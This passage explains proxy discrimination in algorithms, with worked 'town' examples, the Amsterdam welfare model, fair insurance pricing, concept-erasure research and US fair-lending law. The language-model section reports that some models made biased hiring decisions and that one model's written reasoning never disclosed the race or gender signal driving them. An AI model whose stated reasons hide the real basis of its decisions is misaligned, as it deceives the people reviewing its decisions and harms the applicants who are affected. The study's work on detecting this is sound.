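Amsterdam tried both removing and adjusting features in Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The model had 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* also lists data about applicants' homes and housing situations, so the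 model still had some information on where or how people lived.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by an investigative newsroom, gives these results for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
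| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city wanted wrongful flags to be equally likely for every group, so that no group carried more of the burden of needless investigations. By that standard, the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. But flags were correct more often for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch ones.

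Lighthouse Reports' figures imply that city staff had judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones worth investigating. The gap in flags could therefore come from real differences in the applications, from investigators' bias, or from features that stood in for nationality. The published results don't separate these explanations.

The city then *reweighted* the training data. Among applications worth investigating, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. Among the other applications, it did the reverse. The weights weaken the link between nationality and the outcome the model learns to predict.

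In Case 1 of the town, a lender could do this by counting each member who defaulted as 0.65 of a person and each non-member who defaulted as 1.3, with small adjustments for people who repaid. Both classes would then have a default rate of 13%, and so would every neighbourhood. In Case 2, weights chosen in the same way would lower the predicted risk in E from 18%, which is its residents' true risk, to 16%.

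The first version of Amsterdam's model was biased against non-Dutch applicants and men. Reweighting initially worked. The reweighted model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, though the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. In 2023 the city piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It was then more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged.

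The model also sent more people for investigation than the city had intended, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was too low, which the city could easily have fixed. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Amsterdam ended the pilot in November 2023 and returned to its caseworkers. The city's own analysis found that the caseworkers also wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often.

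### Using larger areas

A lender can *coarsen* its data by replacing each neighbourhood's average with the average for a larger area. The effect depends on which neighbourhoods the lender merges. The results below hold in both cases because the neighbourhoods have the same default rates in each.

| Areas | η² | Gap between classes | Prediction for E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five neighbourhoods | 0.37 | 3.7 points | 18% |
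| A, B and C; D and E | 0.29 | 2.9 points | 16% |
| A and E; B, C and D | 0.05 | 0.5 points | 14.25% |
| Whole town | 0 | 0 points | 13% |

Merging similar neighbourhoods does little to narrow the gap. Merging A with E removes most of it, but in Case 2 this also hides most of the real difference in risk. The lender would overstate the risk of everyone in A by 3.75 points and understate the risk of everyone in E by the same amount.

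Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026) show in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* that an insurer can merge customers into one price class without losing accuracy when they have the same expected cost. Price classes that separate customers only by expected cost reveal as little about protected groups as is possible when everyone pays the exact price for their risk. If a regulator demands that the classes reveal less, some prices must become less accurate. In Case 2, every neighbourhood has a different risk, so merging any of them makes prices less accurate.

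An insurer could instead keep its price classes and add surcharges and rebates that cancel out overall. Hansen and colleagues show that the departure from accurate prices needed to reach a given result for each protected group depends on how the groups are spread across the classes. Two sets of classes can reveal the same amount about group membership and still require very different departures, so a measure such as η² is not enough to predict their size.

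In American data, even replacing neighbourhoods with whole towns would keep nearly half of the information about whether someone is Black or White. Location can add little information when the areas are much larger, as in the postpartum depression study.

### Subtracting the group mean

*Centring* replaces a person's value with its difference from the local average. Someone who earns $45,000 in a neighbourhood where the average is $40,000 gets a value of +$5,000. Centred values average zero in every neighbourhood, so they don't correlate with class share or with any other neighbourhood average.

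Centring leaves differences between neighbours in place. If members earn $5,000 less than non-members in the same neighbourhood, their centred incomes also differ by $5,000. Across the town, the average difference in centred income between members and non-members is $3,167, or $5,000 × (1 − η²). A model could still use this difference to infer membership.

Centring also discards the absolute level. A person earning $40,000 in an area that averages $40,000 gets the same value as a person earning $90,000 in an area that averages $90,000, though the second person may find a loan much easier to repay. In Case 2, a model with only centred features would predict an average risk of 13% in every neighbourhood, which is 5 points too low in E and 2.5 points too high in A.

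Centring a figure that is the same for everyone in the group, such as a college's default rate, turns it into zero, which amounts to deleting it. If the model receives both the original and the centred income, it can subtract one from the other to recover the neighbourhood average, much as a model could undo Sharma's feature adjuster.

### Averaging the attribute out

Deleting, coarsening or centring a feature changes it without showing what it measures. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed correcting the coefficients instead. The modeller includes the forbidden attribute in training, so that its own coefficient captures its effect. When making predictions, the modeller replaces each person's attribute with the population average.

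Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, developed the idea for insurers. Let *Y* be the outcome, *Z* the permitted features and *R* the forbidden attribute. A model trained without *R* implicitly computes

ordinary prediction = Σ E(*Y* | *Z*, *R* = *r*) × P(*R* = *r* | *Z*)

where the sum runs over the values *r* of the attribute. The last term is the chance of each value given the person's other features, and it is where the model infers class membership. The *discrimination-free price* replaces it with the overall share:

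corrected prediction = Σ E(*Y* | *Z*, *R* = *r*) × P(*R* = *r*)

In Case 1, the ordinary prediction for E is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10%, or 18%. The corrected prediction is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 10%, or 13%. The other neighbourhoods also get 13%, so the gap disappears. In Case 2, members and non-members in E both have a risk of 18%, so changing the weights doesn't change the prediction, and predictions across the town still range from 10.5% to 18%.

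If 40% of the coefficient on class share came from its role as a proxy for membership, the corrected formula would be 11.2% + 0.06 × class share. The gap would fall from 3.7 points to 2.2.

Pope and Sydnor tested their method on data from an American system that selects unemployed workers for extra help. They report that the method removes proxy effects and predicts better than banning the disputed features. It is still less accurate than a model that uses the attribute fully, and IZA World of Labor (2021) also notes this loss of accuracy. In Case 1, the correction leaves no useful information because the features predicted default only by revealing group membership.

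The correction can also change prices in ordinary insurance data. Bayes Business School's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* describes a motor insurance portfolio in which standard models would charge young members of one minority ethnic group more than they would pay if ethnicity had no direct or indirect influence on prices.

### Why training needs the attribute

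A lender without membership data learns the same formula in both cases, so it can't know whether to set the coefficient on the class share to zero or leave it alone. Prince and Schwarcz's possible remedies for proxy discrimination therefore include collecting data on protected classes and using models that isolate the predictive power of permitted features.

Collecting the attribute raises privacy concerns, and the law may restrict its use in training, but an insurer may not need it for every customer. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022), by Lindholm and colleagues, trains one neural network to predict claims for each possible value of the attribute and to predict the attribute where it is missing. On synthetic data, the network was about as accurate as a conventional one when every record included the attribute. When many records lacked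 it, the network did much better than a model trained only on complete records. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) covers insurers that have only a privacy-protected version of the attribute.

### Objections to averaging out

The corrected price can still differ between classes. In Case 2 the gap of 3.7 points remains, so anyone who objects to members paying more on average will still object. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the protected attribute does not help predict claims once the insurer knows the permitted features. The accurate price still fails three common fairness tests, including *statistical parity*, which requires prices to have the same distribution in every class.

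The researchers see this as a reason to doubt the tests. Whether a feature correlates with the attribute depends on an insurer's customers, so statistical parity could forbid one insurer to use a feature that its competitor may use. That is a strong argument against applying the test to every price, but it doesn't settle whether a society should accept the remaining gap.

Averaging out can even widen the gap between the groups' average predictions. In the earlier example where members are 10 points safer than their neighbours, the corrected formula is 7% + 0.20 × class share. The average prediction is 18.1% for members and 10.8% for others, a gap of 7.3 points, compared with 3.7 points when the lender leaves membership out. Members' true average risk is 11.1%. The method overestimates it because it ignores that members are safer than their neighbours but still counts the full effect of where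 they live.

The estimates may also be unreliable where few members live. Only ten members live in A, but their default rate gets a weight of 30% in the corrected prediction for everyone there. Lindholm and colleagues acknowledge that their definition takes the statistical model as given, and that poor data on a small group can produce a different kind of discrimination.

Corrected prices may not cover an insurer's costs. Suppose membership raises risk from 10% to 20%, but only in E. The town's average risk is then 11.6%, but the corrected predictions, 13% in E and 10% elsewhere, average 10.6%. The insurer could change the weights to make up the difference, but closing the whole gap would require a weight of 80% for members, which brings back the original 18% in E. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) instead keeps the insurer's pricing rule and changes the probabilities that go into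 it. It also offers a way to combine the corrections for several protected attributes.

Competition could cause a further shortfall. If one insurer in Case 1 charged everyone for a 13% risk, a rival with an ordinary model could offer residents of A a price based on 10.5%. If all of A's residents switched, the first insurer's remaining customers would have an average risk of 13.6%, above the 13% it charges for. Lindholm and colleagues list this problem, known as *adverse selection*, among the questions that still need study. A rule that applied to every insurer would prevent rivals from undercutting each other in this way, though low-risk customers could still buy less insurance.

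## What happens when a model's internal representation is constrained

A developer can try to keep race, or another forbidden attribute, out of the numbers a model computes from its inputs, without changing the inputs themselves. This can hide the attribute from simple classifiers, but new or more flexible ones have often recovered it. Constraining the model's decisions can even make those numbers reveal more about the attribute, because a model that must select two groups at equal rates can do so most accurately by inferring who belongs to each.

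### Representations

A neural network computes its prediction in a series of steps called *layers*. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous one into new numbers, and the last layer produces the prediction. The list of numbers produced by an intermediate layer is the network's *representation* of the person. Embeddings of places are representations that another model has already computed.

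Suppose a lender's network reduces an applicant's debts, neighbourhood income and school test scores to an internal representation of two numbers. If either number rises with the neighbourhood's class share, the representation contains information about class membership that the lender never supplied. The later layers use only the representation, so if it contained no information about membership, the predictions wouldn't either. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) traces this idea back at least to a 2013 paper by Zemel and colleagues.

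### Three kinds of constraint

*Fair representation learning* trains a model partly to hide the attribute. The method of Zemel and colleagues starts from people's features, class membership and past outcomes, and assigns people to clusters that replace the original features. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) describes the aim as clusters that do not reveal people's class. Training balances this aim against accurate prediction.

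Such clusters exist in the five-neighbourhood town. One cluster contains everyone from A and a random half of the residents of E, and the other contains everyone else. The first has 90 members of the protected class among 300 residents and the second has 210 among 700, so the protected class makes up 30% of each.

*Adversarial training* uses a network called an *encoder* to turn the input into a representation. One classifier predicts the outcome from this representation, and another, the *adversary*, predicts the forbidden attribute. The adversary learns to reduce its own error, while the encoder and the outcome classifier learn to reduce

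outcome error − λ × adversary's error

The developer chooses λ, the weight given to hiding the attribute relative to predicting the outcome. After training, the developer discards the adversary and keeps the rest of the model.

*Linear concept erasure* edits an existing representation. The developer uses the representations of a sample of people whose attribute is known to derive a formula that can be applied to anyone's representation. In *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), the developer trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removes from the representation the direction that the classifier relied on, and repeats with a new classifier.

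*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, replaces this repetition with a single calculation. It finds the smallest change, measured by average squared distance, that gives both classes the same average representation. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a linear predictor is unable to achieve a lower expected error than a constant guess exactly when these averages are equal. The guarantee covers the data used to calculate the formula, but data from new people may differ slightly.

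The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers. *LEACE* also derives a version for when the developer knows everyone's class, which amounts to regressing the representation on the attribute and keeping what is left over. If the representation is just the class share *p_g*, and *x* is 1 for a member and 0 for anyone else, this gives

adjusted share = *p_g* − 0.367 × (*x* − 0.30)

Members' values fall by 0.257 and non-members' values rise by 0.11, so both classes average 0.30. But each combination of neighbourhood and class now has its own value. In neighbourhood E, for example, members have 0.54 and non-members have 0.91. A decision tree could therefore identify every member in the town, whereas the best guess from the original class share was right for only 82% of residents. The standard version, which doesn't use a person's own class, would give everyone the value 0.30, so nothing about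 class could be recovered from it.

### Testing adversarial training with new classifiers

An attribute may remain in a model's representations even if an adversary fails to recover it during training. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained each encoder on at least 160,000 tweets to help predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user, while hiding the tweeter's race, gender or age. They then froze each encoder and trained a new classifier to recover the attribute from its representations.

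In the sentiment task, the adversary's accuracy on race was 49.0%, no better than chance. The new classifier reached 56.0%, although it had the same design as the adversary and used the same data.

| Task | Hidden attribute | New classifier, no adversarial training | New classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
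| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed more of the information about race than about gender or age, but never all of it. On tweets that the encoder had not seen during training, a new classifier's accuracy on race rose to 59.7%. Using five adversaries at once in the sentiment task lowered accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%. Larger adversaries and heavier penalties helped in only some tasks.

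The race labels are an unusually hard test because the researchers assigned them partly by using the words in the tweets to distinguish African-American from Standard American English. But the gender and age labels came from users' profiles and photographs, and those attributes also leaked.

Rare words may be part of the explanation. The new classifiers consistently predicted the right race label for some tweets, and these tended to contain rarer words than tweets on which the classifiers did no better than chance. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that the encoder had seen too few examples of these words to neutralise them.

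### Erasure against nonlinear classifiers

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still called hiding an attribute from nonlinear classifiers "largely an open problem". Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested earlier methods on tweets and online biographies. Even after the best of these methods was applied, nonlinear classifiers predicted the hidden attribute with accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points higher than always guessing the majority class.

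The researchers' own method, Obliviator, gradually changes the representation to reduce a measure of dependence that captures curved relationships as well as straight ones. In their tests, it reduced the classifiers' accuracy to about chance. Hiding race hurt predictions of sentiment more when the researchers chose data in which 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English.

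Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, reduced the damage further. They trained an encoder together with a *decoder*, a second network that tries to rebuild the original representation. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × dependence on the attribute

The decoder receives the attribute separately, so the encoder can leave it out without making reconstruction harder. In a test on biographies, the researchers hid gender and then predicted which of 28 professions each person had. Their method kept profession accuracy at 74% when classifiers could predict gender about 56% of the time, which is close to chance. Obliviator's profession accuracy was 61% when it used profession labels during erasure and 56% when it didn't. On representations from LLaMA, a newer language model, profession accuracy was 81%, but classifiers could still predict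 gender 63% of the time.

Simai and colleagues also prove that their method hides the attribute from every possible classifier and preserves everything else, provided that the decoder rebuilds the original perfectly and the new representation is fully independent of the attribute. Training on a limited sample guarantees neither condition. The proof also assumes that everything worth preserving is unrelated to the attribute. Segregation breaks this assumption, because a neighbourhood's real risks may be worth preserving and its residents' class is related to where they live.

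### What erasing the class share would cost

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives an upper limit on what can survive when no information about the attribute remains. Write *X* for the original representation, *A* for the attribute and *Z* for the edited representation:

information that *Z* carries about *X* ≤ uncertainty about *X* once *A* is known

The limit is reachable if the classes' representations follow the same distribution apart from relabelling, for example if two classes each have two equally common representations and share none of them. In simulations of this kind, the paper's method reached the limit, while INLP and LEACE left much of the attribute recoverable. On real data the method has to estimate the distributions, so the result is no longer exact.

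In the town, knowing someone's neighbourhood provides 2.32 bits of information, of which 0.27 bits are about class membership. The limit therefore allows a representation of the neighbourhood to keep up to 2.05 bits, but none of that information would help predict default. If the representation contains no information about membership, each group of people who share a value of it must have a class share of 30%, like the two clusters above. Default rates in the town depend linearly on class share, so each group has a default rate of 13%.

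Under this constraint, the lender therefore loses as much as it would by deleting every neighbourhood average. In Case 1, where only a person's own membership affects default, it loses only its ability to infer membership. In Case 2, where only the neighbourhood matters, it would expect 26 defaults among the 200 residents of each neighbourhood, but neighbourhood A would have 21 and neighbourhood E would have 36. Averaging the attribute out of the predictions would have preserved the difference between A and E.

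He and colleagues prove that when the attribute and the outcome are associated, a linearly erased representation that still helps a linear model predict the outcome must also reveal the attribute among people with the same outcome. Suppose the lender in Case 1 edits a risk score so that members and non-members have the same average, and defaulters in each group still score one point higher than people who repay. Since 20% of members default, against 10% of non-members, this difference alone would raise the members' average by 0.1 points. For the averages to be equal, members must score 0.1 points lower than non-members with the same outcome.

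This pattern appeared in hospital chest X-rays, where the goal was to preserve the diagnosis of a collapsed lung and hide whether the patient had a chest tube. After LEACE, the edited images still contained information about who had a tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The edit had looked successful because a classifier that used the edited images predicted the tube less well than the diagnosis alone did.

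Their alternative equalises the averages separately for each diagnosis. It recovered most of the accuracy that LEACE lost and revealed little or no more about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. It does not remove what the outcome itself reveals about the attribute. In Case 1, whether someone defaulted is enough to predict membership with an AUROC of 0.55.

### The Zhao–Gordon bound

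Zhao and Gordon prove that equal selection rates also limit accuracy when the classes have different *base rates*, meaning different real rates of the outcome. Suppose a lender in Case 1 predicts default for the same fraction *s* of each class. Since 20% of members default, the lender must be wrong about at least |0.20 − *s*| of them. By the same reasoning, it must be wrong about at least |0.10 − *s*| of non-members. Whatever *s* is, these two quantities add up to at least 0.10:

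members' error rate + non-members' error rate ≥ |0.20 − 0.10| = 0.10

At least one class must therefore have an error rate of 5% or more. In Case 2, where the base rates are 15.6% and 11.9%, the error rates must sum to only 3.7% or more. More data or a better network cannot lower these minimums while the selection rates stay equal.

The bound matters little in the town because default there is mostly due to chance. In Case 1, a lender that predicted no defaults would satisfy the equal-rates rule with error rates of 20% and 10%, which sum to 0.30. Even an unconstrained lender that knew everyone's class could do no better with yes-or-no predictions. The bound matters more when the features predict the outcome almost perfectly, because equal selection rates then force errors that an unconstrained model would avoid.

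### When equal outcomes encourage inference

Some developers leave the representation unconstrained and penalise unequal decisions instead. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) found in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* that this can make the protected attribute easier to recover. They trained networks to recognise features such as smiling in celebrity photographs, with a penalty on the squared difference between two groups' average scores. For each of 72 combinations of a target and a protected attribute, they tried 12 penalty strengths and then trained a linear classifier to recover the protected attribute from the network's last layer.

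In 71 of the 72 combinations, recovery tended to become more accurate as the penalty grew, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. When the task was to predict whether people had labelled a face attractive, the strongest penalties raised the accuracy of recovering gender by more than eight percentage points, to 98%.

Lohaus and colleagues tested whether the decisions depended on gender. They trained another network with two outputs, one for attractiveness and one for gender, and found a weighted sum of the two that closely reproduced the penalised network's decisions. When they replaced each person's gender score with a typical score for the other gender, up to 30% of the decisions changed. Retraining a network from a different random starting point changed about 7%. In the smiling task, where the penalty had narrowed the gap only from 15 to 10 points, they could not clearly distinguish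 the effect of swapping gender scores from this random variation.

The researchers don't expect the same result from fair representation learning, which tries to remove the attribute from the last layer. But they leave open whether earlier layers would still separate the classes.

A proof by Lipton and colleagues helps explain the finding. Among all rules that equalise selection rates, the most accurate one ranks people by risk within each class and gives each class its own cut-off. A network that doesn't receive the attribute can approximate this rule if its inputs reveal each person's class.

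### Reordering people within a class

A model that can only partly infer the attribute may equalise outcomes by ranking people on irrelevant features. Suppose a lender in Case 2 must refuse 300 of the town's 1,000 residents:

| Rule | Members refused | Non-members refused | Default rate among those refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the riskiest first | 67% | 14% | 16.7% |
| Equal rates, class known | 30% | 30% | 15.3% |
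| Equal rates, only neighbourhood known | 30% | 30% | 13% |

The lender in the second row refuses the riskiest 30% of each class. It openly treats the classes differently, accepting 70 members from E at 18% risk while refusing 50 non-members from C at 11.5% risk.

The lender in the third row could satisfy the rule by refusing everyone in A, the safest neighbourhood, and a random half of E. It would then accept members in D who are more likely to default than the members it refused in A. Any other choice that equalised the rates would also give a default rate of 13%, so the lender would do no better than choosing applicants at random.

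Lipton and colleagues produced this kind of reordering with simulated hiring data. Past hiring depended only on work experience, which averaged 5 years for women and 11 for men. They trained a model that could use sex during training but not when making decisions, and required it to hire men and women at similar rates. The model began to give higher scores to applicants with long hair, which was more common among women. It therefore rejected some short-haired women whom an unconstrained model would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men whom that model would have rejected.

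The example is artificial, but developers using such a method generally face the same incentive. They can improve its results by adding features that predict the protected attribute, even if those features have nothing to do with the job. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) warns that rewarding irrelevant proxies could worsen the injustices these methods are meant to reduce.

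Some methods infer the attribute deliberately. In *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, Lin and Booth (2026) estimate an unrecorded attribute by using possible proxies to sort people into statistical clusters. They then subtract the part of each feature that the clusters predict and limit how much the model's predictions depend on the clusters. They report much smaller disparities on benchmark data, with a modest loss of accuracy.

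The method's weak point is how it chooses clusters. It can select whichever version gives the best predictions or the smallest gap between clusters, but neither criterion shows that the clusters correspond to race or sex. In the town, a clustering that separated homeowners from renters might meet both criteria without changing the gap between members and non-members.

### Language models and college names

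A language model can infer race from a school's name without receiving any statistics about the school. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet whether to interview job applicants. They gave the models real CVs and varied the details that signalled race or gender. The prompts told the models not to discriminate, and in simple tests the gaps between otherwise identical candidates were close to zero.

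The gaps returned when the prompts became more realistic. When prompts included a description of the company, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The differences consistently favoured Black candidates over White candidates and women over men.

To test whether models infer race from colleges, the researchers removed the direct signals of race and added one line saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White college in the same city with broadly similar academic standing (Georgetown or Emory). The open-weight models in this test favoured candidates linked to the historically Black colleges. The models had presumably learned about these colleges from their training text, so a college's name could indicate race much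 as a class share does.

A reviewer who read the models' written explanations would not have found the bias. The researchers examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the signal of race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the internal representations of four open-weight models. They compared a model's average representation of text about Black people with its average for text about White people, which gave them a direction associated with race. While the model read a CV, they moved its representation along that direction to the midpoint between the two averages:

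edited representation = original − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

They did the same for gender, at every layer and for every word or word fragment. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that a simpler edit, deleting the direction, is a special case of LEACE when the representation is already standardised.

The edits reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below one. This included the college test, even though the researchers had found the race direction using other text that contained no CVs. That result is their best evidence that the models were inferring race from the college, since differences in prestige or academic focus between the two kinds of college could also have explained the original gap.

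The edits lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, and 1.1 and 3.7 for the two Gemma-3 models.

The study measured hiring decisions and didn't test whether a nonlinear classifier could still recover race from the edited representations. Such edits may also not work as well on other prompts. Karvonen and Marks cite a 2025 study by Nguyen and Tan in which edits to two smaller models removed only about half of the racial bias and worked poorly when the prompt was reworded.

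## How the law treats proxies

American and European law both forbid lenders from using a proxy, such as a neighbourhood's default rate, as cover for deliberate discrimination. They differ over proxies that no one intended the model to find. In the European Union, a lender must justify a neutral rule that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage. In the United States, the main federal credit regulation dropped a similar requirement in July 2026, but some state laws and, for mortgages, the Fair Housing Act still impose one.

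### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

*Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a forbidden attribute. A lender does this if it refuses Black applicants, or if it refuses everyone in a mostly Black neighbourhood in order to keep Black applicants out. Disparate treatment doesn't require hostility. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court held that an employer could not make women pay more than men into a pension fund, even though women live longer on average.

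*Disparate impact* occurs when a neutral rule burdens one class more than others without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where a company required a high-school diploma and certain test scores for better jobs. These excluded far more Black applicants than White ones, and the company could not show that they measured ability to do the work. Federal regulators began applying the same idea to credit in 1977 and called it the *effects test*.

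The effects test has three steps. Suppose a lender in the five-neighbourhood town refuses everyone in neighbourhood E. It refuses 53% of the protected class and 6% of everyone else, which is a disproportionate effect. The lender can answer that E has a default rate of 18%, compared with 11.75% elsewhere, so the rule meets a legitimate business need. The rule is still unlawful if another method would meet that need just as well with a less disproportionate effect.

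### The 2026 credit rule

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the effects test from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), appeared in the Federal Register on 22 April and took effect on 21 July. Under its new commentary, a neutral criterion violates the Act only if it functions as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic.

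The CFPB argues mainly from the wording of the statutes. Employment law forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker because of race, and the Fair Housing Act forbids anyone to "otherwise make unavailable" a home. Both phrases refer to effects. The credit statute forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and the CFPB reads that phrase as banning only intentional discrimination.

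Opponents reply that Congress had *Griggs* in mind when it expanded the Act in 1976. A Senate report from that year said courts and agencies were free to consider the effects of a creditor's practices. The Act also makes punitive damages depend partly on how far a violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB answers that a committee report cannot override the statute, and that the damages provision may refer to different degrees of intent.

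The Fair Housing Act's section on lending has no wording about effects either, yet the Supreme Court has held that it covers disparate impact. This is a harder point for the CFPB, which replies that the Court relied on neighbouring provisions that have no equivalent in the credit statute.

The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that it does, with little analysis, and two have assumed so without deciding. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts rather than agencies have had final authority over what a statute means. A borrower can therefore still bring a disparate-impact claim under the Act, but the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* says the court would have to reject the CFPB's interpretation.

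### A proxy that the model found by itself

Suppose the lender gives its model neighbourhood default rates along with many other features, and training gives those rates a large coefficient. In Case 1, where only a person's own membership affects default, the rates are useful only because they reveal class. The lender's liability under Regulation B depends on what its staff intended:

| Why the lender uses the rates | Before July 2026 | Now |
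|---|---|---|
| To refuse more members of the class | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Training gave them weight, and nobody asked why | Unlawful unless justified | Lawful |
| A test showed that they work only by revealing class, and the lender kept them | Unlawful unless justified | Unsettled |

In the second row, the lender isn't liable because nobody designed or applied the rates with the necessary intention. The training algorithm searched for features that reduce error, and an algorithm has no intention in the legal sense. The lender would not be liable even if the model reproduced the effect of membership almost perfectly.

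The third row is harder. Suppose the lender runs the add-back test, and the rates' coefficient falls to zero once the model includes membership. The lender could cite *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about a hiring preference for veterans, nearly all of whom were men. The Supreme Court held that a discriminatory purpose means acting because of the effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. The lender could argue that it wants accurate predictions and regrets the effect on members.

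An applicant could reply that the rates are accurate only because they identify members of the class, so a lender that keeps them for their accuracy is choosing them for what they reveal about class membership. *Manhart* supports this reply, since accurate predictions did not excuse charging women more. It seems the stronger argument in Case 1, but it fails in Case 2, where the neighbourhood itself affects default. Commenters asked the CFPB what evidence would prove disparate treatment, and it left the question to the courts.

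The rule therefore gives lenders a reason not to run the test, because a lender that never learns what effect a feature has is less likely to have intended that effect. Some commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may still estimate applicants' race to check for discrimination. The CFPB declined, saying that adequate guidance would be too detailed for a regulation, but it did not forbid the practice.

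The word "advantaging" also creates a risk for lenders that adjust a model to help a class. Upstart's model, for example, compared the incomes of graduates from minority-serving colleges only with those of graduates from similar colleges. An applicant from another college could now argue that the adjustment was designed to favour people by race.

Several commenters told the CFPB that disparate-impact liability matters most for automated models, because intent is hard to prove. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) likewise calls laws against intentional discrimination inadequate for harms from AI. The CFPB replied that disparate-impact liability could burden developers and discourage models that expand access to credit, and that in any case Congress had already made this policy choice.

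Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, they didn't ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027. On 29 October, the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed a second suit in Massachusetts. NCLC's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) explains that this suit also challenges the CFPB's new limits on lending programmes for disadvantaged groups and its weaker ban on discouraging applicants. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the CFPB may well win there.

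### Prince and Schwarcz on unintentional proxies

Prince and Schwarcz argue in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020) that a firm can discriminate by proxy without knowing it if membership in a protected class predicts something the firm cares about. The firm sees only that a neutral practice works. If it withholds the attribute from a model, the model will use substitutes unless other data measure more directly whatever makes the attribute predictive.

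Prince and Schwarcz present this as close to inevitable, but it seems to depend on the data. In the patient records discussed earlier, a thousand medical features added little to what names and addresses revealed about race. The argument is more convincing where a lender has good proxies for the attribute and poor data on what causes borrowers to default.

The effects test may not have solved the problem either. Barocas and Selbst argued in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that an employer can often justify a model by showing that it predicts a legitimate outcome. In Case 1, neighbourhood default rates would pass this check because they reveal class. Pauline Kim was more hopeful in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017), arguing that existing employment law could require employers to show more than a correlation. A court applying this approach to credit could ask why the neighbourhood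 rates predict default, and the lender in Case 1 would have no good answer.

### Mortgages and state law

The CFPB's rule doesn't change the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and other loans secured on a home. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Act covers disparate impact, though a claimant must identify the policy that causes the disparity. The Court relied partly on an exemption that lets property appraisers consider factors other than race and the other protected characteristics. It reasoned that an appraiser who considers a neighbourhood's schools isn't acting because of race, so the exemption would be pointless unless the Act also covered unintended effects.

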